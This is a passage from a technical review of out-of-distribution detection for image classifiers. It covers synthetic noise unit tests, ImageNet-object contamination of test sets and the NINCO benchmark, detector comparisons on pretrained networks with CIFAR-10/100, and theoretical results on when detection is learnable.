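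Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 40 of them (10%) at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs. *In or Out?* recommends reporting the number of failed tests, because an average can hide a complete failure. For example, a detector that accepted every black image but rejected every image in the other 16 tests would have an average FPR95 of only 5.9%.

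The number of failures is a crude measure too. The black images differ only in size and file format, so 400 of them are hardly more informative than one. A detector that accepts black images may also accept white and grey ones for the same reason, so one weakness can count as three failures. But similar tests can give very different results. With one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 2.8% of the monochrome images and 100% of the black ones.

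### Test photographs that contain ImageNet objects

Unlike a noise image, a test photograph may well contain an ImageNet object. To find out how often this happens, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each test set commonly used with ImageNet. They ignored unclear cases. The table gives the share of images that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Share with an ImageNet object | Example |
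|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | "hayfield", when "hay" is an ImageNet class |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi, when "mushroom" is a class |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | various |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | various |
| Textures | 25.6% | a "striped" texture that is a zebra |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | "analytical balance", when "scale" is a class |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | various |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | various |

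Some of these overlaps are visible in the labels. Others are accidental, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky", and people will notice them only by looking at the picture.

These images distort a detector's score because the test counts a correct decision as an error. Suppose a share $p$ of the test images contain an in-distribution object. If the detector accepts a share $a$ of those and a share $f$ of the real outliers, then

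$$\text{measured FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

If $p = 0.4$, a good detector might accept 95% of the images with ImageNet objects and 10% of the real outliers, which gives a measured FPR95 of 44%. A worse detector that accepts 50% of the images with ImageNet objects and 35% of the real outliers has a measured FPR95 of 41%, so it appears better.

*In or Out?* describes a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a mistake. ResNet-50, a weaker network, recognised nothing, and the test counted its rejection of the image as correct. Removing such images from Species lowered the ViT's FPR95 by 25.6 points with plain confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were photographs that contained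 an ImageNet object.

To get a clean test set, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any that showed, or might have shown, even part of an ImageNet object. They also read the class definitions strictly. For example, a Sumatran orangutan does not count as an outlier, because the ImageNet class for orangutans lists "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. The score on NINCO is the mean of the 64 classes' FPR95s, so each class has equal weight regardless of its size.

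The older sets are still in use. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) tests on both NINCO and SSB-hard. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) also tests on both, but it includes a warning about the contamination and also reports NINCO separately. With one ConvNeXtV2 network, its detector accepted 22.4% of NINCO and 46.9% of SSB-hard. If the ImageNet objects in SSB-hard score like other ImageNet photographs, even a perfect detector would accept about 40% of SSB-hard, so most of the detector's acceptances there may be correct.

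### The same detectors on both tests

*In or Out?* compares eleven detectors on 26 trained classifiers. Four use only the network's outputs: plain confidence, the largest logit, the energy, and KL-matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class. The other seven also use the last hidden layer's features. Among those new here, ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. The cosine detector uses the angle between an image's features and the average features of each class, and relative cosine applies a softmax to these values.

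The table gives the number of failed unit tests for four of the networks, with the mean FPR95 on NINCO in brackets. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers, while ConvNeXt and BiT are convolutional networks. All but DeiT3 were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Detector | ViT | ConvNeXt | BiT | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0 (51.9%) | 1 (47.2%) | 11 (67.8%) | 3 (67.3%) |
| Largest logit | 0 (37.8%) | 0 (41.1%) | 10 (62.0%) | 1 (72.8%) |
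| Energy | 0 (36.9%) | 1 (43.3%) | 10 (63.2%) | 0 (87.6%) |
| KL-matching | 0 (50.3%) | 2 (54.9%) | 11 (64.9%) | 4 (64.6%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0 (27.5%) | 4 (49.6%) | 0 (50.0%) | 14 (64.0%) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0 (31.2%) | 5 (42.4%) | 0 (45.1%) | 14 (59.4%) |
| ViM | 2 (32.6%) | 4 (41.5%) | 0 (40.7%) | 8 (60.0%) |
| ReAct | 0 (38.5%) | 0 (40.5%) | 8 (57.1%) | 6 (90.2%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 (62.7%) | 0 (51.8%) | 0 (58.0%) | 14 (74.4%) |
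| Cosine | 0 (46.0%) | 0 (44.2%) | 0 (51.6%) | 7 (67.1%) |
| Relative cosine | 0 (45.0%) | 0 (42.6%) | 0 (54.4%) | 1 (56.9%) |

The mismatch between results on the synthetic tests and on NINCO is clearest for DeiT3. The energy detector passed all 17 tests but accepted 87.6% of NINCO images as in-distribution. The relative Mahalanobis detector failed 14 tests, yet only relative cosine accepted fewer NINCO images. On ConvNeXt, ViM beat plain confidence on the photographs but accepted every black, white and grey image.

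The results depend on the network as much as on the detector. Plain confidence failed 11 tests on BiT and none on ViT, while the Mahalanobis detector passed every test on both but failed 14 on DeiT3. Of all 26 networks, ViM and the two Mahalanobis detectors each failed more than one test on at least 21, compared with 7 for the two cosine detectors.

Uniform and low-frequency noise can also give opposite results on the same network. With DeiT3, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 99.5% of the uniform noise but only 6.2% of the low-frequency noise, while ReAct passed the uniform noise test but accepted 48.5% of the low-frequency noise. With BiT, ReAct reduced the energy detector's FPR95 from more than 27% to 4.8% on uniform noise, but only from 65.2% to 61.5% on low-frequency noise.

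NINCO's averages also hide large differences between classes. The best combination in the study, ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. It accepted no gramophones, but ConvNeXt with the same detector accepted 88% of them, even though plain confidence on ConvNeXt rejected them all.

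### Why a detector accepts a black image

Müller and Hein, who had also worked on NINCO, later traced many of these failures to the length of the feature vector. An image with little variation in colour often produces weak activations throughout a network and therefore a short feature vector. They found that in the affected networks, short vectors tend to have small Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image is an outlier.

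The formula for the distance shows how this can happen. Write the features as $t\,u$, where $t$ is the length and $u$ the direction. The squared distance to the average $\mu_k$ of class $k$ is

$$t^2\,u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u \;-\; 2t\,u^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;+\; \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. For a long vector, the first term dominates and the distance is large. As $t$ approaches zero, only the last term remains, and the direction no longer matters.

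Suppose a class has 100 independent features, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical photograph from the class has a squared distance of about 100 from the class average, because each feature contributes 1 on average. An image whose features are all zero has a squared distance of $100 \times 0.5^2 = 25$, so the detector would give it a better score for class membership than practically any real photograph.

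Müller and Hein tested the explanation by rescaling the features of outliers. Lengthening an outlier's feature vector made it easier to detect, and shortening the vector made it harder. They fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distance. This reduced the number of failed unit tests from 5 to 0 on a ConvNeXtV2 network, from 10 to 0 on a SwinV2 and from 14 to 0 on a ViT with CLIP pretraining, which learns from images and their captions. Eight of the 17 tests consist of flat colours, so the 14 failures must have included at least six kinds of noise or blobs.

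The remedy also helped with photographs. On NINCO, it lowered the SwinV2's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the average over 44 networks from 53.8% to 42.9%. However, it raised the FPR95 of a ViT closely related to the one in the table, from 31.3% to 35.7%. That network's feature lengths were already about as even as the Mahalanobis detector assumes, which also fits the good unit test results of the ViT in the table.

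Short feature vectors cannot explain every failure, because the nearest-neighbour detector in *In or Out?* also divides features by their length and still failed 14 tests on DeiT3.

### Do noise tests matter in practice?

Failures on simple synthetic images can matter in practice, even though nobody deploys a classifier to look at uniform noise. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein argue that black, white and grey images are realistic inputs because a camera can break or something can cover its lens. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, whose industrial benchmark also includes synthetic images, add corrupted data and transmission errors as other possible causes.

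This reply is good for blank frames but weaker for uniform noise. Sensor noise normally lies on top of a scene, and only an unusual fault, such as reading encrypted data as pixels, produces an image of independent uniform values. For low-frequency noise, the reply is somewhere in between, because a badly out-of-focus lens produces similar soft patches, but they keep the colours of the scene.

Blank frames are also easy to catch without a detector. A program can reject any image whose pixel values have a standard deviation close to zero, and a similar check on neighbouring pixels would catch uniform noise. An operator can therefore fix the weakness easily once they know about it, and the unit tests can reveal it before a camera fails.

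Simple synthetic inputs are useful mainly because a failure can reveal a fault that also affects ordinary photographs. Feature length made the Mahalanobis detector accept blank images, and correcting for length nearly halved the SwinV2's errors on NINCO. Passing is much weaker evidence about how a detector handles photographs, as the energy detector on DeiT3 shows.

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of this kind. Its dataset has 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, falling through an industrial sorting machine. Krumpl and colleagues avoided contamination by running one class at a time and cleaning the machine between classes. The 25 types of synthetic outlier include uniform and smooth noise, with 500 images of each. The table gives FPR95s for some of the 22 detectors tested, averaged over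 two network architectures, four classification tasks and three training runs.

| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 14.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.8% | 33.6% | 20.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 36.9% | 23.7% |
| ODIN | 47.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |
| Plain confidence | 68.8% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| RankFeat | 92.4% | 89.0% | 93.8% |

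Plain confidence accepted slightly more of the synthetic images than of the non-food objects, which include glass and stones. GRAM, which uses correlations between features in several layers, rejected nearly all of the synthetic images. Every training photograph has the same blue background, which probably helps because a detector can reject many synthetic images for lacking it. Krumpl and colleagues also report results at a threshold that accepts 99% of good items, because throwing away 5% of good food is too wasteful. At this threshold, GRAM accepted 2.4% of the synthetic images and plain confidence accepted 79.7%.

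These averages don't show how many types a detector fails, which the unit tests were designed to measure. An average of 14.1% over 25 types could mean that ViM accepted every image of three or four types and almost none of the others, or that it accepted about 14% of each type, which would count as 25 failures under the 10% rule.

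## Large pretrained models on CIFAR-100 and on noise

Outlier exposure improved detection of CIFAR-100 by training a classifier on millions of photographs labelled as outliers. Pretraining can also use millions of photographs, but it uses them to teach a network general visual features before the network is fine-tuned on a smaller dataset such as CIFAR-10. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan found that pretrained networks are much better at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. There is little evidence about how these networks perform on noise.

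### Fine-tuned vision transformers

Fort and colleagues mainly used vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The networks had already learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Fort and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on one CIFAR dataset and tested on the other. They used no outliers in training.

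With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. The best pretrained transformer reached 96.2% with the Mahalanobis detector and 92.1% with plain confidence. With the datasets swapped, it reached 98.5% with Mahalanobis and 97.8% with confidence. Outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images had scored about 84% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and 96% with CIFAR-10, even though its training outliers came from the same source as the test images.

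The table gives results for several pretrained networks in the harder direction, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
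| ViT with convolutional first layers | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT pretrained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Classification accuracy does not explain the differences. The larger BiT, a convolutional network, classifies slightly more photographs correctly than the plain ViT but scores 5.4 points lower with the Mahalanobis detector. The last two rows help separate the effect of labels in pretraining from the effect of architecture. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but the one pretrained with labels scores 4.3 points higher. The one pretrained without labels still beats the earlier record.

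When the best transformer detected 95% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, it also wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. In the easier direction, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the outliers, it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The researchers also did the easier task themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10 photographs among 3,780 images, and had an AUROC of 95.9%. This isn't directly comparable with the transformer's 98.5%. A person who only answers yes or no has a single threshold, so their AUROC is the average of their success rates on the two datasets. At the threshold above, the transformer's average success rate is about 94.1%, slightly below the human figure.

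### A few labelled outliers, or only their names

In a second experiment, Fort and colleagues assumed a developer has collected a few outliers. They trained a linear classifier on the transformer's features, with outputs for the in-distribution and outlier classes. The detection score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the in-distribution classes. One labelled photograph per outlier class, ten in all, raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 98.7%. Ten per class raised it to 99.5%. For a transformer without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 88.7% and 95.7%.

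This is a good way to handle expected outliers, but the test outliers are no longer unseen, because they come from the same classes as the training examples. The examples also provide information that better features alone could not, such as which vans count as "automobile" in CIFAR-10 and which as "bus" in CIFAR-100.

The third experiment used CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs collected on the internet. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two vectors, whose product $z$ measures how well they match. Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the in-distribution classes and the names of the outlier classes, then computed

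$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{in}} e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{i \in \text{in}} e^{z_i(x)} + \sum_{j \in \text{out}} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Suppose CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, and a photograph of a bus matches "truck" at 22, "automobile" at 21 and the other CIFAR-10 class names far less. If those are the only names available, the probability of "truck" is 73%. If the outlier names include "bus" and the photograph matches it at 25, the in-distribution score, which is the combined probability of the CIFAR-10 names, falls to 6%.

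| In-distribution and test outliers | In-distribution names only | Outlier names added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 96.9% | 99.95% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 93.1% | 99.7% |

CLIP needed no CIFAR photographs for this, and the only outlier name for the house numbers was "number". But the names must be informative. When Fort and colleagues replaced the outlier names with "the opposite of" each in-distribution name, the AUROC fell to 71.9% for CIFAR-10 and 61.4% for CIFAR-100, both below the results with no outlier names. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) objects that a list of outlier names is not available in practice. The figures in the middle column are fairer for outliers that nobody anticipated, and 69.5% is well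 below what ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers achieve.

### Scores on the CIFAR pair up to 2026

Recent work often freezes the pretrained network's weights and fits only a detector to its features. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors that need no labels, using the DINO family of image encoders, which are also trained without labels. One detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the slope and curvature of the estimated density around an image are typical of in-distribution data.

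*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) compared DINOv2, CLIP and a pretrained ResNet-50 with several detectors. The table shows some of the paper's AUROCs next to the 2021 result.

| Network | Detector | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 98.5% | 96.2% | Fort and colleagues |
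| DINOv3 large, frozen | ReSCOPED | 96.9% | 94.3% | Barkley and colleagues |
| DINOv2, frozen | nearest neighbour | 97.6% | 93.0% | Bhuyan |
| DINOv2, frozen | diffusion model density | 96.3% | 92.3% | Bhuyan |
| CLIP, frozen | nearest neighbour | 91.1% | 69.9% | Bhuyan |
| ResNet-50, frozen | nearest neighbour | 77.5% | 64.2% | Bhuyan |
| ResNet-50 trained on the in-distribution | plain confidence | 88.5% | 74.1% | Bhuyan |
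| ResNet-50 trained on the in-distribution | Mahalanobis | 83.0% | 48.3% | Bhuyan |

None of the 2026 results in the table beats the fine-tuned transformer of 2021, but frozen networks now come close without in-distribution labels. Larger networks score much higher. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, the label-free Mahalanobis detector scored 86.4% on CIFAR-100 with the small DINOv3, 92.3% with the medium one and 97.0% with the large one.

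The pair still separates strong networks from weak ones, especially with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, where scores in the table range from 48.3% to 96.2%. It is much less useful for comparing detectors on a strong network. On the large DINOv3, the two detectors of Barkley and colleagues scored 97.0% and 96.9% on CIFAR-100. That difference is about the size of the sampling error, which is roughly 0.1 points for an AUROC near 97% with 10,000 test images from each dataset. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels. Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer" among the CIFAR-10 images that their transformer scored as most like CIFAR-100.

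Detectors that do not use the best encoders have more room for improvement. In *VOLTA*, three detectors scored 80.2%, 84.2% and 86.1% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a harder case with the datasets swapped. On a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the better of two distance detectors reached only 63.5% on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both datasets reached 95.3% on the same features, so the features contained information that separates the datasets, but the detectors failed to use it. Balachandran calls this pair intrinsically hard, but the 96.2% reached by Fort and colleagues suggests that the difficulty depends largely on the network.

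Large pretrained models have more room for improvement on harder test sets. Barkley and colleagues also used 200 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution. The label-free Mahalanobis detector on the large DINOv3 scored 90.8% on NINCO, the hand-checked set of photographs, and 86.5% on SSB-hard. The choice of detector still mattered less as the network grew, with the average gap between their two detectors falling from 9.3 points for the small DINOv3 to 3.7 for the medium one and 0.5 for the large one.

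### Is CIFAR-100 still unseen?

The detector uses features from a pretrained network, so the network's pretraining data should count when deciding whether a test distribution is unseen. By that standard, the classes of CIFAR-100 are not new to these models. ImageNet contains many of them, and a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the internet almost certainly contains wolves, buses and bottles.

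The overlap is large enough that some researchers avoid it. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) uses a transformer pretrained on 611 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out the 389 that are similar or identical to classes in CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR accounts for only part of the 389, because all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes come from ImageNet. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) uses the same transformer alongside DINOv2, which it describes as free of leaked class information because DINOv2 learned without labels. However, DINOv2 may still have learned from photographs of the same kinds of object.

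Outlier exposure trains a network on images marked as outliers, whereas pretraining does not identify any outliers. ImageNet-21k contains both dogs and wolves, so a network pretrained on it can learn features that distinguish them, but only the later CIFAR-10 data make dogs part of the in-distribution.

An experiment by Balachandran shows that a distance detector can reject a class the network was trained on if images of that class are left out of the data used to fit the detector. The networks had learned all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with labels. Balachandran then treated one class, or a group of five, as the outliers. The better detector's AUROC was between 81% and 100% when the outlier images were left out of the fitting data, and between 25% and 78% when they were included.

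Familiar outliers can still be a problem for some kinds of pretraining. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10 and used plain confidence as the detection score. Their familiar outliers were held-out photographs from 30 ImageNet classes.

| Pretrained network | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | AUROC on familiar ImageNet classes |
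|---|---|---|
| ViT, with labels | 90.7% | 98.2% |
| ViT, without labels (DINO) | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 84.8% | 69.4% |

Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels groups the images of each class into a tight cluster, which tends to lie outside the regions that the new final layer assigns to CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images more scattered, and some of them fall in those regions. They found the same weakness in CLIP. To fix it, they ignore the final layer and measure distances between features, as the nearest-neighbour detector does. This may partly explain why DINOv2 does so well with that detector in Bhuyan's comparison.

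Miyai and colleagues class CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar because its small, blurry pictures look unlike ImageNet photographs. That is reasonable for image style but not for content, since the two datasets share many classes.

### What happens without the overlapping classes

The cleanest way to measure the effect of overlap is to remove the outlier classes from pretraining and repeat the test. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for three-dimensional shapes, removing every class identical or related to those in the test, and detection performance fell slightly. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) made a similar comparison with pictures of office objects, in a task where a model must group images of new classes, and also found only a marginal difference. Both point out that removing classes leaves less data for pretraining, which could account for some or most of the loss.

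*In or Out?* splits the 64 outlier classes of NINCO by whether they also occur in ImageNet-21k, instead of retraining the network. Most networks and detectors did better on the classes that do. The paper's best combination, a ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, had an FPR95 of 31.7% on the classes outside ImageNet-21k and 27.5% over all 64. The two groups contain 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

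These results make it unlikely that familiarity alone explains the high scores of pretrained models, but none of them involve CIFAR-100. A direct test would be to pretrain one transformer on the 611 remaining ImageNet classes and another on 611 randomly chosen classes, with the same number of images, and compare how well they distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

Such a test would still not deal with copies of the test images. The CIFAR photographs and CLIP's training data both came from the web, so the same pictures could be in both, probably at a larger size in CLIP's data. Finding them would require a search for near-duplicates, because a count of shared classes would miss them.

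### Do the gains carry over to noise?

Fort and colleagues did not test noise. Their other outliers were textures, house numbers and photographs of scenes, and the best transformer also did well on these. Barkley and colleagues used house numbers and faces, and Balachandran tested 24 pairs of standard datasets without any synthetic noise. A literature search found no result on uniform or low-frequency noise that clearly came from a pretrained encoder with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution. It did find two studies that tested pretrained networks on both kinds of noise, *In or Out?* and the later work of Müller and Hein, but both use ImageNet as the in-distribution.

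Those two studies show that pretraining does not guarantee good results on noise. With the Mahalanobis detector, one pretrained ViT passed all 17 synthetic tests and another failed 14. The correction for feature length that removed those failures also helps when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. Müller and Hein averaged FPR95 over six sets of photographs, textures and digits, and the correction lowered the average from 25.5% to 18.6% for a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and from 79.5% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18. The difference between the two networks is far larger than the effect of the correction, but the six sets include no noise, so these results cannot show whether the ViT's advantage extends to noise.

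Results on house numbers suggest that better detection of CIFAR-100 need not mean better detection of other outliers. Moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raised the label-free Mahalanobis detector's score on CIFAR-100 by 10.6 points but lowered its score on house numbers from 99.7% to 98.3%. With the medium DINOv2, the same detector scored 95.2% on CIFAR-100 and only 82.9% on house numbers, which are supposed to be the easier outliers. The choice of detector partly explains this, since a nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2 scored 97.8% on house numbers in Bhuyan's tests.

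Bhuyan's tests on CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 test photographs damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions, come closer to testing on noise. With density models fitted to the features, DINOv2 was best on CIFAR-100, at 96.4%, but reached only 56.9% on the corrupted photographs. The pretrained ResNet-50 reached 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.1% on the corrupted photographs. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's low score to its features, which hardly change when an image is blurred or noisy. That is an advantage for a classifier, because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. For the same reason, CIFAR-10C images are not outliers in the sense of belonging to no class.

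For each image, Bhuyan's own method uses the score from whichever of the three encoders rates it most unusual. It scored 94.2% on CIFAR-100 and 96.3% on the corrupted photographs. In a separate run without the ResNet-50, the score on corrupted photographs fell by 12.7 points, while the score on CIFAR-100 rose by one point. An encoder that helps detect low-level damage can therefore slightly weaken detection of unfamiliar objects.

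CLIP is also fairly insensitive to added noise. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) corrupted both the in-distribution photographs and the outliers, and found that the AUROC stayed stable under most kinds of noise and blur but dropped more with isolated black and white pixels. Both groups of images still contained objects or scenes that CLIP could recognise, though. An encoder may respond quite differently to noise with no image underneath, so none of these results can be used to predict the score on pure noise.

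The ImageNet results do not settle the matter for CIFAR either, because CIFAR images are enlarged before they reach these encoders. Bhuyan uses smooth interpolation to enlarge each picture sevenfold, from 32 to 224 pixels across. This turns uniform noise from independent pixels into soft patches about seven pixels wide, closer to low-frequency noise than to the pixel-level static in the ImageNet tests. Low-frequency noise made at CIFAR size, with blur widths of 1 to 2.5 pixels, is stretched to widths of roughly 7 to 18, near the lower end of the 10 to 85 pixels used for ImageNet. A pretrained encoder might therefore represent the two CIFAR noise sets more similarly than a small network trained at the original size does.

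## From a few test sets to a claim about all inputs

A pretrained model's score on CIFAR-100 does not show how well it detects noise or any other kind of outlier left out of the test. Adding test sets helps, but a detector can pass them all and still fail on another kind of outlier. A broader claim therefore needs assumptions about which outliers the detector will encounter.

### Outliers placed where the score is high

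Suppose a detector accepts an input when its score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. The accepted inputs form the region

$$A = \{x : s(x) > t\}$$

Suppose $A$ contains even one outlier $z$, and let $Q$ be the distribution that produces only $z$. The detector accepts everything from $Q$, so its FPR95 on $Q$ is 100%. If $z$ also scores higher than 99% of in-distribution inputs, the AUROC on $Q$ is at most 1%.

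This construction fails only for a detector that accepts no outliers, and real detectors accept many. When Meinke and Hein attacked uniform noise images, six of their ten detectors scored the resulting images higher than nearly every photograph. Retraining on images from $Q$ changes the region $A$, but the construction also applies to the new region.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a related result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For practically any score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of the in-distribution, there are other distributions on which it does no better than guessing. A score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, so many different inputs share each score. Another distribution can produce each score as often as the in-distribution does, but make different inputs with that score more likely.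 The scores are then distributed identically, so the AUROC is 50%.

In their example, the in-distribution is a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the score is its log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. One outlier distribution reflects points so that both coordinates have the same sign. Another moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The point (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8) under the reflection and (0.71, 0.71) on the diagonal. All three are at distance 1, so they get the same score. A score based on the difference between the coordinates would detect the points on the diagonal, because their coordinates are equal, but it would miss other outliers.

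Under this theorem, any distribution other than the original counts as an outlier distribution. For images, that could be an odd selection of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, which nobody would want a detector to reject. The theorem therefore shows that a developer has to specify which outliers matter, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also conclude, but not that recognising objects from other classes is impossible. A density ratio that ranks images perfectly for one kind of outlier can be useless for another.

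They also show that a small error can ruin detection. Suppose the in-distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and one kind of outlier consists of 10,000 others. A density model mistakenly gives 1% of its total probability to the outliers, spread evenly. Each outlier then has probability $10^{-6}$, and each in-distribution image has $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model's average log-likelihood on in-distribution images is only 0.01 below that of a perfect model, and 99% of the images it generates are in-distribution. But every outlier has a higher likelihood than every in-distribution image, so the AUROC is 0%. A model's good fit to its own data is therefore weak evidence about how it will rank outliers. Errors like this may explain why density models trained on CIFAR-10 give such high likelihoods to images of house numbers.

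### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask which assumptions would make success possible. Their paper received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In their setting, an algorithm sees only in-distribution examples and must produce a rule $h$ for accepting or rejecting inputs. Leaving class labels aside, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of in-distribution inputs that the rule rejects and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of outliers that it accepts. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers, the overall error is

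$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Each pair of an in-distribution and an outlier distribution is one situation in which a detection algorithm might be used. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best available rule in all of them as its training data grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation.

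A necessary condition is that the lowest possible errors add up in the same way:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Because the training data contain no outliers, they give the algorithm no information about $\alpha$. The algorithm therefore has to find one rule that nearly minimizes both kinds of error at once.

Overlap between the distributions can make this impossible. Suppose in-distribution inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and outliers are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Accepting everything makes no errors on in-distribution inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. But half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where no rule can tell them apart. If half of all inputs are outliers, every rule is wrong at least 25% of the time. Fang and colleagues warn that near outliers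 may overlap with the in-distribution in this way, and give CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as an example of a near pair.

Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution inputs and outliers don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the training data could be the same whether a gap holds unseen in-distribution inputs or outliers. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, fully connected networks of a fixed size cannot overcome this problem.

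With finitely many possible inputs, a large enough network can succeed in principle. For example, it could memorise the training images and reject everything else. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it accepts nearly all in-distribution inputs once the training set contains nearly every image that can occur. The theorem applies to digital images because they are finite in number, but it does not help in practice because 256 possible values at each of 3,072 positions give about $10^{7398}$ images of CIFAR size.

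Another positive result assumes that some rule in a suitably limited set makes no errors, and that an equal mixture of in-distribution inputs and outliers has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere. The second assumption limits how tightly outliers can cluster, because their own density can be at most $2b$. If $b = 2$ and the input space has volume 1, a region with 1% of the volume can hold at most 4% of the outliers. This excludes the earlier construction, which put every outlier at a single point.

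Fang and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, detection is learnable when outliers are far enough from the in-distribution data, and that a nearest-neighbour detector can then work. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every scenario. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to the usual evaluation measures.

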